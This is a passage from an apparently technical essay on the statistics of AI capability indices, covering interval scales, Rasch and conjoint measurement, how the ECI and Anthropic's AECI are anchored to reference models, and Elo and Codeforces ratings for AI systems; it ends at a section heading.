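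Stevens held that an interval scale needs a practical way to establish that two intervals are equal. Makers of thermometers did this by marking off equal volumes of expansion. He also gave a test for the scale type: if the values still serve their purpose after being squared or cubed, the scale isn't an interval scale. On the ECI, the only way to establish that two intervals are equal is to apply the logistic curve and compare the log-odds.

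Stevens judged that most scales in psychology were ordinal. He warned that averages on such scales are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal, but he didn't want to ban them, because they often led to useful results. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes his underlying rule as using only statistics that stay the same when one set of numbers is replaced by another equally legitimate set. Not all statisticians accept this rule. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply the typology ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of developments in data analysis. For an AI index, the rule is still a useful check on claims, even if banning every calculation that breaks it would be too strict.

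Psychologists have particular difficulty establishing equal intervals because they cannot combine two people's abilities and measure the total, the way someone can put two lumps of clay on a balance together and confirm that their weights add up. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter, argues that critics were right that the methods of physics don't suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement was impossible.

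#### Conjoint measurement

In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory of measurement that needs no joining of objects. It is called conjoint measurement because it measures two things jointly from their combined effect. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, explain how it applies to tests. Put people in the rows of a table, questions in the columns, and chances of success in the cells. Then ask whether some order-preserving transformation of the cells makes every cell the sum of a row number and a column number:

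M( chance of success ) = ability + easiness

If such a transformation exists and some technical conditions hold, abilities and easiness values both lie on interval scales with a common unit.

The order of the cells alone allows some checks. One is that the rows must have the same order in every column, so a person who does better on one question must do better on all of them, and the same must hold for the columns. Another is called double cancellation. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be three abilities and b₁, b₂ and b₃ three levels of easiness. If the table shows that

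a₂ + b₁ ≥ a₁ + b₂ and a₃ + b₂ ≥ a₂ + b₃

then adding the two lines and cancelling a₂ and b₂ gives

a₃ + b₁ ≥ a₁ + b₃

This is a prediction about two cells that neither starting comparison included. If a table violates it, no transformation can make the table additive. Passing both checks is necessary for additivity but doesn't prove it.

The Rasch model fits this form directly, with M as the log-odds and easiness as the negative of difficulty. This is the basis of the claim that Rasch models produce interval scales. Perline and colleagues stress that Luce and Tukey's theory doesn't determine the transformation. The normal curve with equal slopes is additive too. The logistic curve is favoured for a statistical reason, which is that under the Rasch model, a person's total number of correct answers holds all the information their answers give about their ability.

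Perline and colleagues then checked the claim on real data. They took nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released American prisoners, such as whether they had finished school or had a record of drug use, and treated them as test questions measuring the capacity to complete parole. One program fitted the Rasch model. Another searched for the order-preserving transformation that came closest to making the table additive, without assuming a logistic curve. The two programs' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.997, and their item estimates 0.985.

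That is good evidence that the logistic spacing was more than a convention here. But the additive model didn't fully hold. For six of the nine items, the estimated easiness changed with the group's ability, which shouldn't happen if the Rasch model is right.

The ECI fails the ordering check even if its own formula is exactly right. Whether ARC-AGI or WeirdML is harder depends on the model's ability, so the benchmarks don't have the same order of difficulty for every model. Any two benchmarks with different slopes will swap order at some ability level. The additive theory that supports Rasch scales therefore doesn't apply to the ECI. Running Perline and colleagues' comparison on AI models would also require a nearly full table of results, but most cells in Ho and colleagues' data were empty.

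Even a perfectly additive table leaves one choice open. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that the usual representations in classical physics multiply the two quantities, and that taking logarithms to get a sum is equally satisfactory. For a Rasch scale, the multiplying version is

odds of success = strength ÷ difficulty

where strength is e^ability and difficulty has been converted in the same way. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced, but the matching strengths are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the later step is 2.7 times as large as the earlier one. The predictions are identical. Anyone who says that the steps are equal has already chosen to think of ability as something that adds.

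#### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued for decades that psychologists assume traits such as ability are quantities without testing whether they are. People can be ranked on a trait without differing by amounts. The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* reports his view that standard practice may be inadequate to show that mental attributes are quantitative, and the statistician Klaas Sijtsma's view that taking this seriously would require major changes in psychology. According to this objection, fitting a Rasch or two-parameter model doesn't test whether ability is a quantity, because both models already represent ability as a number.

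One of Michell's arguments is a paradox. If every question were perfect, so that everyone above a certain ability got it right and everyone below got it wrong, the results would rank test-takers without error but wouldn't show how far apart they are. Those distances show up only when the questions are imperfect and answers vary. Michell thinks it would be odd for better measurement to destroy the interval scale. Lewis's partial answer is that a question whose success rate rises gradually with ability gives a chance of success, which contains more information than the yes or no from a question with a sharp threshold. This works only if the variation in answers reflects ability rather than noise.

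The paradox has practical relevance for AI benchmarks because a benchmark's slope largely reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If an index were built from single tasks, each with a sharp threshold between failure and success, it could only rank the models.

### What happened when economists rescaled school tests

Educational researchers have long faced a similar problem. To follow pupils from year to year, they link tests of increasing difficulty into one scale, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks. Lewis calls this the closest human parallel to the ECI and notes that the choice of method can make the same pupils appear to spread out or bunch together as they grow older.

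*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, shows how much a finding can depend on the choice of scale. Researchers had reported that the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children grew during the first years of school. Bond and Lang rescaled the scores from two large national surveys in ways that kept their order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Bond and Lang concluded that all the growth up to first grade, and some of the growth from first to third grade, probably came from the choice of scale.

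Suppose the typical pupil in one group scores 20 in first grade and 60 in third grade, while the typical pupil in another group scores 30 and then 75. The gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 15. On a natural logarithmic scale, which keeps every pupil's rank the same, the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.22. Whether inequality grew or shrank therefore depends on the choice of scale.

The AI equivalent would be a claim that the gap between two countries' models, or between open and closed models, is widening. If both groups are improving, the gap covers a different part of the scale each year, so whether it widens in index points may depend on how the points are spaced there.

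As a remedy, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of schooling that children with that score in that grade eventually completed, in *The Black–White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K–7* (2018). This makes the unit years of education, which has meaning outside the test. After they corrected for measurement error in the tests, the black–white gap was large and roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade.

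Doing the same for AI would mean replacing an index score with the average later value of some result, such as work completed or money earned. This would solve the problem of units, but equal steps would then be equal in dollars or hours, not in ability. It would also be harder than in schools. Bond and Lang could observe the education of thousands of children years later, while an AI model is out of date within months and its earnings depend on its price, its rivals and the software around it.

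### The case that AI capability has no good y-axis

Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay extends these doubts from single tests to every general measure of AI. Lewis separates two links in any measurement, one from the score to what the test measures and one from what the test measures to what the reader cares about.

Both links can be fairly loose and still preserve a ranking. For example, someone who beats you on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. The links must be very tight to preserve the sizes of differences in ability. They are tight for sprinting, where a person who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. But running speed is only loosely related to being good at football, so a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better.

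By this argument, even a flawless Rasch scale for AI would have equal intervals only in how readily models answer benchmark questions, and the relation between that and ability could be nonlinear anywhere on the scale. Lewis contrasts autopilots, where nearly all the value may lie in the last fractions of a percent of reliability, with scientific breakthroughs, where going from no successes to a few may matter far more than going from a few to many. The same rise in log-odds would have quite different importance in the two cases.

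Lewis also argues that the benchmarks and the models aren't independent, because designers make tests that separate the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores would still climb quickly on one benchmark after another, and progress might look steady. The ECI formula can distinguish this case from real steady progress, since narrower benchmarks have steeper slopes, but only by assuming that all benchmarks share one curve. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and suspects that this contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024. He accepts that the pattern also fits a real acceleration that the formula measured correctly.

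Intuition provides a weak check on whether equal steps are equally impressive. Ho and colleagues' method made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that people had got used to the many models released in between, or that sparse data made the estimates for the older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the distances come from modelling assumptions and were not meant to match people's impressions. The mismatch still counts against defining equal steps as equally impressive ones, since people's opinions are the best available record of impressiveness.

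In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka doubts that combining many benchmarks cancels out their distortions, because the same habits and pressures shape many of them. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

Lewis does not call the numbers meaningless, since people can order some gaps as well as some positions. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger. Similarly, Lewis grants that capability is closer to a linear function of the ECI than of the ECI raised to the power of 250. But he objects that ruling out absurd alternatives is far from enough to support claims about rates of progress.

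### Replies to the essay

One reader replied that temperature isn't as simple as the essay implies. Thermometers that use different physical effects are calibrated to agree at two points and can differ elsewhere. Engineers handle this by building a model that predicts the outcome they need from what they can measure, and by checking it continually. The reader also thought questions about general capability were too broad and preferred specific ones, such as how likely a model is to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

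That fits Lewis's advice to argue about specific matters in their own units. It also lowers the standard the ECI must meet. An index with slightly uneven steps can still predict benchmark scores well, and researchers can test those predictions in a way they can't test whether equal steps mean equal gains in ability.

Another reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with the essay. A third argued that the ECI and METR's time horizons express the same thing in different units, so a straight line on one is an exponential curve on the other. The arithmetic is right, as the adding and multiplying versions of the Rasch model show, but the argument supports Lewis more than it answers him, because if both scales describe the same progress, the shape of the line depends partly on the choice of units.

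Lewis suggested that economic measures such as revenue are the least bad option. Revenue has a natural unit, but that doesn't make it safe to extrapolate. One reader noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

A reader asked Lewis why he called the choice of curve "relatively minor" in one place and relied on it heavily in another. Lewis separated the question of which curve to use for all benchmarks from the question of whether one curve fits them all. He said that changing the common curve would shift individual scores and some rankings but leave the broad rise over time much the same. He compared this to measuring with rulers whose marks are unevenly spaced. Short distances may be badly wrong, but a long distance measured with several such rulers laid end to end will be about right. He also found that the ECI has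 a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so the exact spacing contributes little to the overall picture.

This reply holds if the spacing between marks varies without a pattern. Suppose the true length of each 5-point step varies at random between half and one and a half times the average. The typical error is then 29% for a single step, but about 10% for a stretch of eight steps, or 40 points.

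If the spacing of the marks drifts in one direction, equal steps on the scale don't mean equal gains in ability. Suppose each 10-point step represents 20% more ability than the one below it. The step from 140 to 150 is then about twice as large as the step from 100 to 110. The ranking would still be perfect and the graph would look smooth, but a constant gain in index points would hide a steady acceleration in ability. Lewis's analogy for the shared-curve assumption, that rulers laid end to end must all have the same length, covers this case.

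The reader also proposed refitting the ECI with other common curves, and using only benchmarks older than the model in question, to see whether signs of acceleration remain. Lewis expected them to remain and said this wouldn't settle his doubts, but if the acceleration vanished under another curve, that would be strong evidence against it. He also suggested simulations to find out whether slight differences between the benchmarks' curves could produce a large false acceleration, or whether that would take distortions bigger than any in the data. Simulations would show how large the problem is, which neither the general argument nor the broad correlation with rank can do.

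### Which claims survive a change of scale

If one logistic curve fits every benchmark, the only harmless change to the ECI is a linear rescaling. If each benchmark may have its own curve, every order-preserving transformation is harmless, and fewer claims remain:

| Claim | Survives linear rescaling | Survives any order-preserving transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 scores above GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes |
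| There is a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| A model has passed GPT-5 | Yes | Yes |
| The median model this year scores above last year's median | Yes | Yes |
| A model should score 59% on WeirdML | Yes | Yes, if the benchmark's curve changes along with the scale |
| The gap from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 is larger than the gap from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which lies between them | Yes | Yes |
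| The gap from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | Yes | No |
| A model at 140 is halfway between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | Yes | No |
| One company's models have a higher average score than another's | Yes | Not always |
| The lead of one group of models over another is widening | Yes | Not always |
| Progress follows a straight line | Yes | No |
| The yearly gain has doubled | Yes | No |
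| Claude Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5 | No | No |

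## Fixing a scale to named reference models

Linearly rescaling the ECI changes the scores but not how the gaps between them compare, so Epoch AI has to choose one of infinitely many equally good scales. It does this by fixing the scores of two named models. This choice affects how certain all the other scores look and how they change over time.

### Why two fixed models are enough

Benchmark scores determine neither the zero nor the unit of the ECI, and pinning one model settles only the zero. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 could sit at 131 or at 1,300 and the formula would still predict the same benchmark scores. Pinning GPT-5 at 150 settles the unit too, and every other score follows:

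ECI = 130 + 20 × (model − Sonnet) / (GPT-5 − Sonnet)

Here each name stands for that model's ability on whatever raw scale the fit used. The numbers for Sonnet and GPT-5 are set by convention, and the benchmark results then determine where GPT-4 belongs. A publisher who also pinned GPT-4 to a chosen number would be making a claim about its ability that could be wrong.

Ho and colleagues fixed their scale to a benchmark instead of to models. They set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65, a number they admit isn't informative by itself. The unit also depended on a single easy test, which they expect o1 and o3 would both ace. If new results had raised the estimate of WinoGrande's slope by 10% relative to the other benchmarks' slopes, every gap between models would have grown by 10%.

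Epoch AI now uses all its benchmarks to fix its raw scale, setting their average slope to 1 and their average difficulty to zero. If it added a benchmark 4 raw units harder than the average of the other 41, every model's raw score would drop by about 0.1. Published scores don't show this shift, because the conversion that sets the reference models to 130 and 150 cancels it. The choice of raw scale could still affect published scores slightly through the priors, which Epoch AI sets on that scale.

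The same conversion works on Ho and colleagues' numbers, and the results can be compared with the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in late 2025:

| Model | Ho and colleagues' scale | Converted to 130 and 150 | ECI, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 136.5 |
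| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.8 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 149.6 |

Most models are within a point of their ECI score. The exceptions are o1-mini and o3, which are off by 1.5 and 2.4 points, so the two fits differ in their ability estimates for these models and not just in units. GPT-5 isn't exactly 150 in the last column because Epoch AI fixed the score at 150 for its medium reasoning setting, not the high one.

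### What pinning does to the other scores

Anthropic runs its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), fitted mostly to benchmarks it hasn't published. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and capabilities report published with the model), Anthropic notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale at 130 "so it has no CI" (confidence interval). Sonnet's ability is no better known than that of other models, but the uncertainty about it is included in their scores instead.

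Let r be a model's position relative to the anchors, so that r is 0 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 at GPT-5 and 2.2 at a score of 174. An error of one point in GPT-5's estimated ability moves the model's score by r points, and an error of one point in Sonnet's moves it by r − 1 points. Suppose the fit places every model, anchors included, with an independent error of 1 point (one standard deviation). The published scores then have these errors:

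| Published score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 140, halfway between the anchors | 1.2 |
| 150, level with GPT-5 | 1.4 |
| 160 | 1.9 |
| 174, level with Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.7 |

The choice of reference models determines which part of the scale appears precise. For a model scoring 174, two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about GPT-5 and about a seventh from uncertainty about the model being scored. Fixing GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 would reduce the error for other models at the top of the scale to 1.4 without any new data, but would raise it to 2.2 for models around 130.

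Pinning also keeps an anchor's score fixed when the evidence about it changes. If new results make GPT-5 look weaker, it stays at 150 and the models above it go up. In late 2025 Epoch AI scored o1 at about 140.7 and o3 at 144.2. In its later study of the frontier trend, they scored 142.7 and 147.1. GPT-5 was at 150 both times, so its lead over o3 shrank from about 6 points to about 3. o3's reasoning setting can't explain this, since its medium and high settings were only 0.1 points apart. Epoch AI says scores "may shift slightly" when it refits the index, but 3 points is larger than most of the leads people argue about.

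Scores for single subjects use the general index's unit. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the institute keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' abilities on the chosen benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's 170 on mathematics is therefore in the same unit as its overall score, although GPT-5's mathematics score needn't be 150. A score of 160 on the Cyber ECI, however, comes from a separate fit. The general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds some and refits the whole index with its older statistical method.

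### The two Claude 3.5 Sonnets

Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October. Epoch AI fixes its scale to the June model, and in late 2025 it scored the October model at 133.59.

The first AECI chart appeared in April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistician who has consulted for both METR and Epoch AI, Anthropic accidentally pinned the October Sonnet to 130 and corrected this nine days later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The text of the Mythos Preview card doesn't name an anchor, so the claim rests on the statistician's reading of the chart. The claim is plausible because the later card for Claude Opus 5 names the June model as the anchor.

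If Epoch AI's late-2025 values are correct, the October Sonnet is 16.41 points from GPT-5. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the mistaken chart stretches that distance to 20 points, a factor of 1.22.

| Correct score | Score on the mistaken chart |
|---|---|
| 130 (June Sonnet) | 125.6 |
| 133.6 (October Sonnet) | 130 |
| 140 | 137.8 |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 150 |
| 160 | 162.2 |

Scores for models below GPT-5 are too low and scores for models above it are too high, by 0.22 points for every point of distance from GPT-5. Yearly gains are also 22% too large, so a trend of 14 points a year becomes 17. The trend slope ratio, which Anthropic uses to look for acceleration, doesn't change, because the same factor multiplies both the recent and the earlier gain. The ratios of 1.86 to 4.3 in the Mythos Preview card would therefore have been the same with the correct Sonnet model.

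Anthropic's fitted trends are roughly consistent with the slip. The line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 15.7 points a year on the first chart and by 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card. The slope therefore fell by 13%, while undoing the slip should lower it by 18% with Epoch AI's values. The AECI may place the two Sonnets closer together than the ECI does, and Anthropic refits the index for each card, so the comparison is inconclusive.

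Because of the error, anyone who took the number of points per doubling of the time horizon from the public ECI and applied it to the mistaken chart would have counted 22% too many doublings.

Even with correct anchors, the two indices aren't interchangeable, because sharing two anchors only guarantees that the scales agree at those anchors. Anthropic warns that AECI scores aren't directly comparable to ECI scores, and that only a few models and evaluations link its internal results to the public ones. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists the model at 157 on the public index, while Anthropic calculated 154.1 from 11 evaluations.

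### The "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" as a unit

Ho and colleagues suggest describing gaps in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", because many AI researchers have used both models. On their scale, that jump is 1.05 units, and o1-mini on its high setting is 0.56 units above GPT-4, or about half a jump.

Jumps are a useful unit because a number of jumps is one gap divided by another, so it doesn't depend on the original scale's zero or unit. The mix-up of the Sonnets would therefore have cancelled out. The original scale must still be an interval scale.

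The size of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. Epoch AI's late-2025 data include two, at 125.7 (March 2023) and 122.2 (June 2023). GPT-5 is 24.3 points above the earlier version and 27.8 above the later one. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is between 0.9 and 1.0 times that jump, provided that GPT-4's estimate hasn't changed much since late 2025.

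Most readers probably learn only a little more from that sentence than from "174". Ho and colleagues ask what tasks anyone should expect from a system two jumps better than today's best, and remembering the earlier models doesn't answer that. They also doubt that people can reliably sense the difference between two models. Many people who started using chatbots recently have never tried GPT-4, and they can't try a model that its maker has withdrawn. For a reader with a particular kind of task in mind, an expected score on a similar benchmark is usually the better translation.

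The choice of reference models also affects how large a gain sounds. Ho and colleagues describe a projected gain of 1.65 units both as three jumps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and as two jumps from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The same gain is about 1.6 jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5. All three descriptions are correct, so a writer can make the gain sound larger by choosing a smaller jump.

### Version numbers and reasoning settings

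Version numbers are a much worse unit, because companies choose them and no rule ties them to test results. The Claude Sonnet models, run without extended reasoning, scored as follows in Epoch AI's late-2025 data:

| Model | ECI | Gain over the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 120.1 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133.6 | 3.6 |
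| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 | 1.8 |

An update that kept the old name raised the score by 3.6 points, while the move to a new whole version number raised it by 0.1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 7.8 points between May and September 2024 with no change in its version number. GPT-4 lost 3.5 points between its March and June versions.

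Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering, which can affect the score more than the model's version does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 140.2 with extended reasoning, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it. More reasoning effort doesn't always produce a measurable gain. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on medium effort and 149.6 on high.

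Epoch AI lists different settings of the same model separately. Anthropic also treats each setting as a separate model in the AECI fit, but counts only a model's highest-scoring setting towards the trend. Using only the top score is sensible for tracking what a company can build, but it may overstate what a customer on the default setting gets.

A model's rank is no steadier as a reference point. Claude Opus 4.7 scored one point above its predecessor and ranked third of 176 models when it came out in April 2026. Later that year, with a score of 157, it ranked thirtieth of 240 because stronger models had come out.

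### How publishers reset their scales

An index that averages test scores has no anchor models, so replacing the tests can shift every score at once, as happened when scores dropped on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. METR measures time horizons in human working hours, a unit that comes from outside the tests, so the scale doesn't need anchor models, though corrections to the method still change the results.

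Anthropic refits the whole AECI with every new card and says the resulting shifts are well within the index's error bars. The set of evaluations behind a new model's score also varies, from 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic handled this well for Opus 4.8 by also scoring two older models on the same 11 evaluations. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Claude Mythos Preview.

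The most thorough reset in Anthropic's cards concerns a single task, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. The measured speed depended on which processor a run happened to get. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed the processor, ran recent models again and printed the old and new speedups side by side:

| Model | Earlier value | After the re-run | New value divided by old |
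|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× | 1.46 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× | 1.43 |

No single factor converts old values into new ones, because Mythos Preview's speedup was 1.4 times that of Opus 4.6 before the reset and 2.0 times afterwards. A reader who compared the new figure for Mythos Preview with the old one for Opus 4.6 would have mistaken much of the correction for progress. A discrepancy remains, since this table lists 42.4× as the earlier value for Mythos Preview while that model's own card lists 51.9×.

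### Choosing and replacing anchors

Epoch AI has said that it may revisit its two calibration points. There is a case for doing so, because the best model is now further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rules would limit the damage from a change:

- Name the exact release and reasoning setting of each anchor. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" was ambiguous by 3.6 points.
- Choose anchors that are far apart. If each has an error of 1 point, the distance between them has an error of 1.4 points. That is 7% of a 20-point gap but 28% of a 5-point gap, and every other gap on the scale inherits the percentage.
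- Choose models that score in the middle range on many benchmarks. The June Sonnet scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath, so harder tests will reveal almost nothing more about it.
- Use at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw it, so researchers can still run it on benchmarks that don't exist yet.
- Replace an anchor while the old and new ones still share plenty of benchmarks, and give the new one the score it had in the last edition. The numbers then carry on without a break, but any error in that score becomes permanent. If a model pinned at 174 really belonged at 172, with GPT-5 still at 150, every gap would be 9% too large from then on.
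- Publish old and new scores together for a good number of models, not just for the anchors, and date each edition so that readers can tell which scores belong together.

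## Rating AI systems on chess and Codeforces scales

An Elo scale needs only one reference model, while the ECI needs two, because the odds of winning already fix the Elo unit. People can also take part in the same contests, so models can get ratings that chess players and programmers understand. This works well only while humans still provide real competition.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, designed his system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. The expected score of player A against player B is

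expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions, chosen so that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

| Lead in rating points | Odds | Expected score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 174 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
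| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 2.30 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 4.61 |

The Elo expected-score formula is a logistic curve written with powers of 10 instead of powers of e. One unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 rating points.

### Strengths and multiples

Like the Rasch model, the Elo formula has a multiplying version, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Each player has a strength, and the chance of winning is that player's share of the two strengths added together:

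strength = 10^(rating / 400)

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A player rated 1400 has ten times the strength of a player rated 1000. Strength has a true zero, for a player who always loses. Adding 100 points to every rating multiplies every strength by 1.78 and leaves their ratios unchanged, so strengths form a ratio scale. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent and adds about 120 rating points.

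These multiples describe only how often one competitor beats another. A sprinter who always finishes a tenth of a second ahead has infinite strength relative to the runner-up but is only slightly faster. The multiples also depend on the format of the contest. A player who beats an opponent in 64% of single games has a lead of 100 points. The same player would win about 81% of nine-game matches, so ratings based on matches would show a lead of about 250 points. If one model outranks another on a programming site 999 times out of 1,000, its strength there is about 1,000 times as great, but that doesn't make it 1,000 times as useful to an employer.

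### Linking chess engines to human players

Testing groups such as the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rate chess programs, known as engines, by playing them against one another. These games measure the rating differences between engines. Putting the engines on the International Chess Federation (FIDE) scale, which rates people, requires adding the same constant to every engine's rating, and only games between engines and rated people can determine that constant.

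That was possible while people could still win. In 2006 the engine Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion, by 4 points to 2, which by itself suggests a lead of about 120 rating points. Engines have become much stronger since, and games against them now say little about the size of the gap. The table assumes 100 games in which one side always wins:

| True lead of the engine | Points a human should score | Typical error in the estimated lead |
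|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 rating points |
| 400 | 9 | 60 |
| 800 | 1 | 175 |
| 1000 | 0.3 | 310 |

If a human loses all 100 games to an engine, the engine's lead is probably more than about 600 points, but the result doesn't show how much more. Top engines are therefore rated through games against somewhat weaker engines, which are rated against weaker ones, and so on down to engines that people could once beat. An error at one step carries over to every engine above it, and the method assumes that the gap between two engines would be equally large if both were rated against people.

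Draws also make rating gaps harder to interpret. A draw counts as half a win, so in 100 games, 28 wins and 72 draws give the same 64% score, and the same 100-point lead, as 64 wins and 36 losses. As engines approach perfect play, almost every game between them is a draw. An engine that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 points. To get more decisive games, testers start from openings that favour one side and let each engine play both sides. This widens the gaps, so their size depends partly on which openings the testers choose.

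### Giving a language model a chess rating

To rate a language model at chess, researchers usually have it play engines with known ratings. *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes a simple version, which searches for the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the model's total score, with a correction for White's first-move advantage. The search stops 400 points above the strongest opponent, so a model that won every game would not get a meaningful rating. A player that chose moves at random was rated −122, which is valid because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

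Chess ratings estimated from games against engines can be inaccurate because the engines' own ratings can be inaccurate. Stockfish, a leading engine, has settings that limit its strength to a chosen Elo level. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess engines written by coding agents, checked these settings against two engines with CCRL ratings of 1820 and 2150. The settings labelled 2400 and 2600 were about 100 points apart in play, and those labelled 1800 and 2200 were about 300 apart. A programmer who trusted the labels would therefore overstate the improvement of an engine that went from matching the lower setting in either pair to matching the higher one. The same setting also plays more strongly on a faster computer.

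Google DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) uses two separate ratings. The internal rating came from games among the project's own agents and is valid only for comparing them. The researchers used Stockfish at several strengths to fit a straight line from internal ratings to published ones. If the slope of such a line isn't 1, a 400-point gap can't mean odds of 10 to 1 on both scales.

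There is no standard procedure for rating AI systems at chess. According to the survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), some projects have their model play people on a live site, while others have it play the chess engine Stockfish at fixed levels. The projects are split about evenly between three rating systems, Elo, BayesElo and Glicko-2. The survey concludes that the ratings aren't comparable between papers or with ratings on Lichess and Chess.com.

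*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) compared a specialised model, Queen, with general-purpose frontier models. Each model played 32 games in total against eight engines. The paper used the known strength of Leela, a neural-network engine, to place the results on the Lichess scale. Queen reached 2697, more than 600 points above Sol and more than 450 above Gemini. The paper converts these leads into win rates of 97.4% and 94.6%, which imply gaps of roughly 630 and 500 points.

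With 32 games, the typical rating error is at least 60 points if every game has a winner and the opponents are evenly matched, and larger if they are mismatched. Queen's lead is much larger than this error, but some of the rating changes during its training are not. Its last four versions were rated 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697, in that order. The 105-point fall and the recovery after it could both be mostly noise.

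### How Codeforces rates people

Codeforces is a website that has run programming contests since 2010. Contestants get a few hours to solve several problems of increasing difficulty. Their programs must pass hidden tests, and contestants lose points for taking longer and for failed attempts.

Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov (2015) explained in *Open Codeforces Rating System* how the site extends Elo's formula to contests with many participants. Before a contest, the system calculates each person's expected place as one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other participant finishes ahead. Before one round in 2015, the contestant tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, while Petr, rated 3029, had about 10.7.

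After the contest, the system takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places and finds the rating at which that mean would be the expected place. The person's rating then moves halfway towards that rating. If Petr had won that round, the system would have calculated the rating with an expected place of √(10.7 × 1), or 3.3. A small final correction stops ratings from inflating over time.

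A Codeforces rating depends only on who finished ahead of whom. Solving a hard problem counts only if it improves a contestant's place, and the margin of victory doesn't matter.

### How laboratories estimate a model's rating

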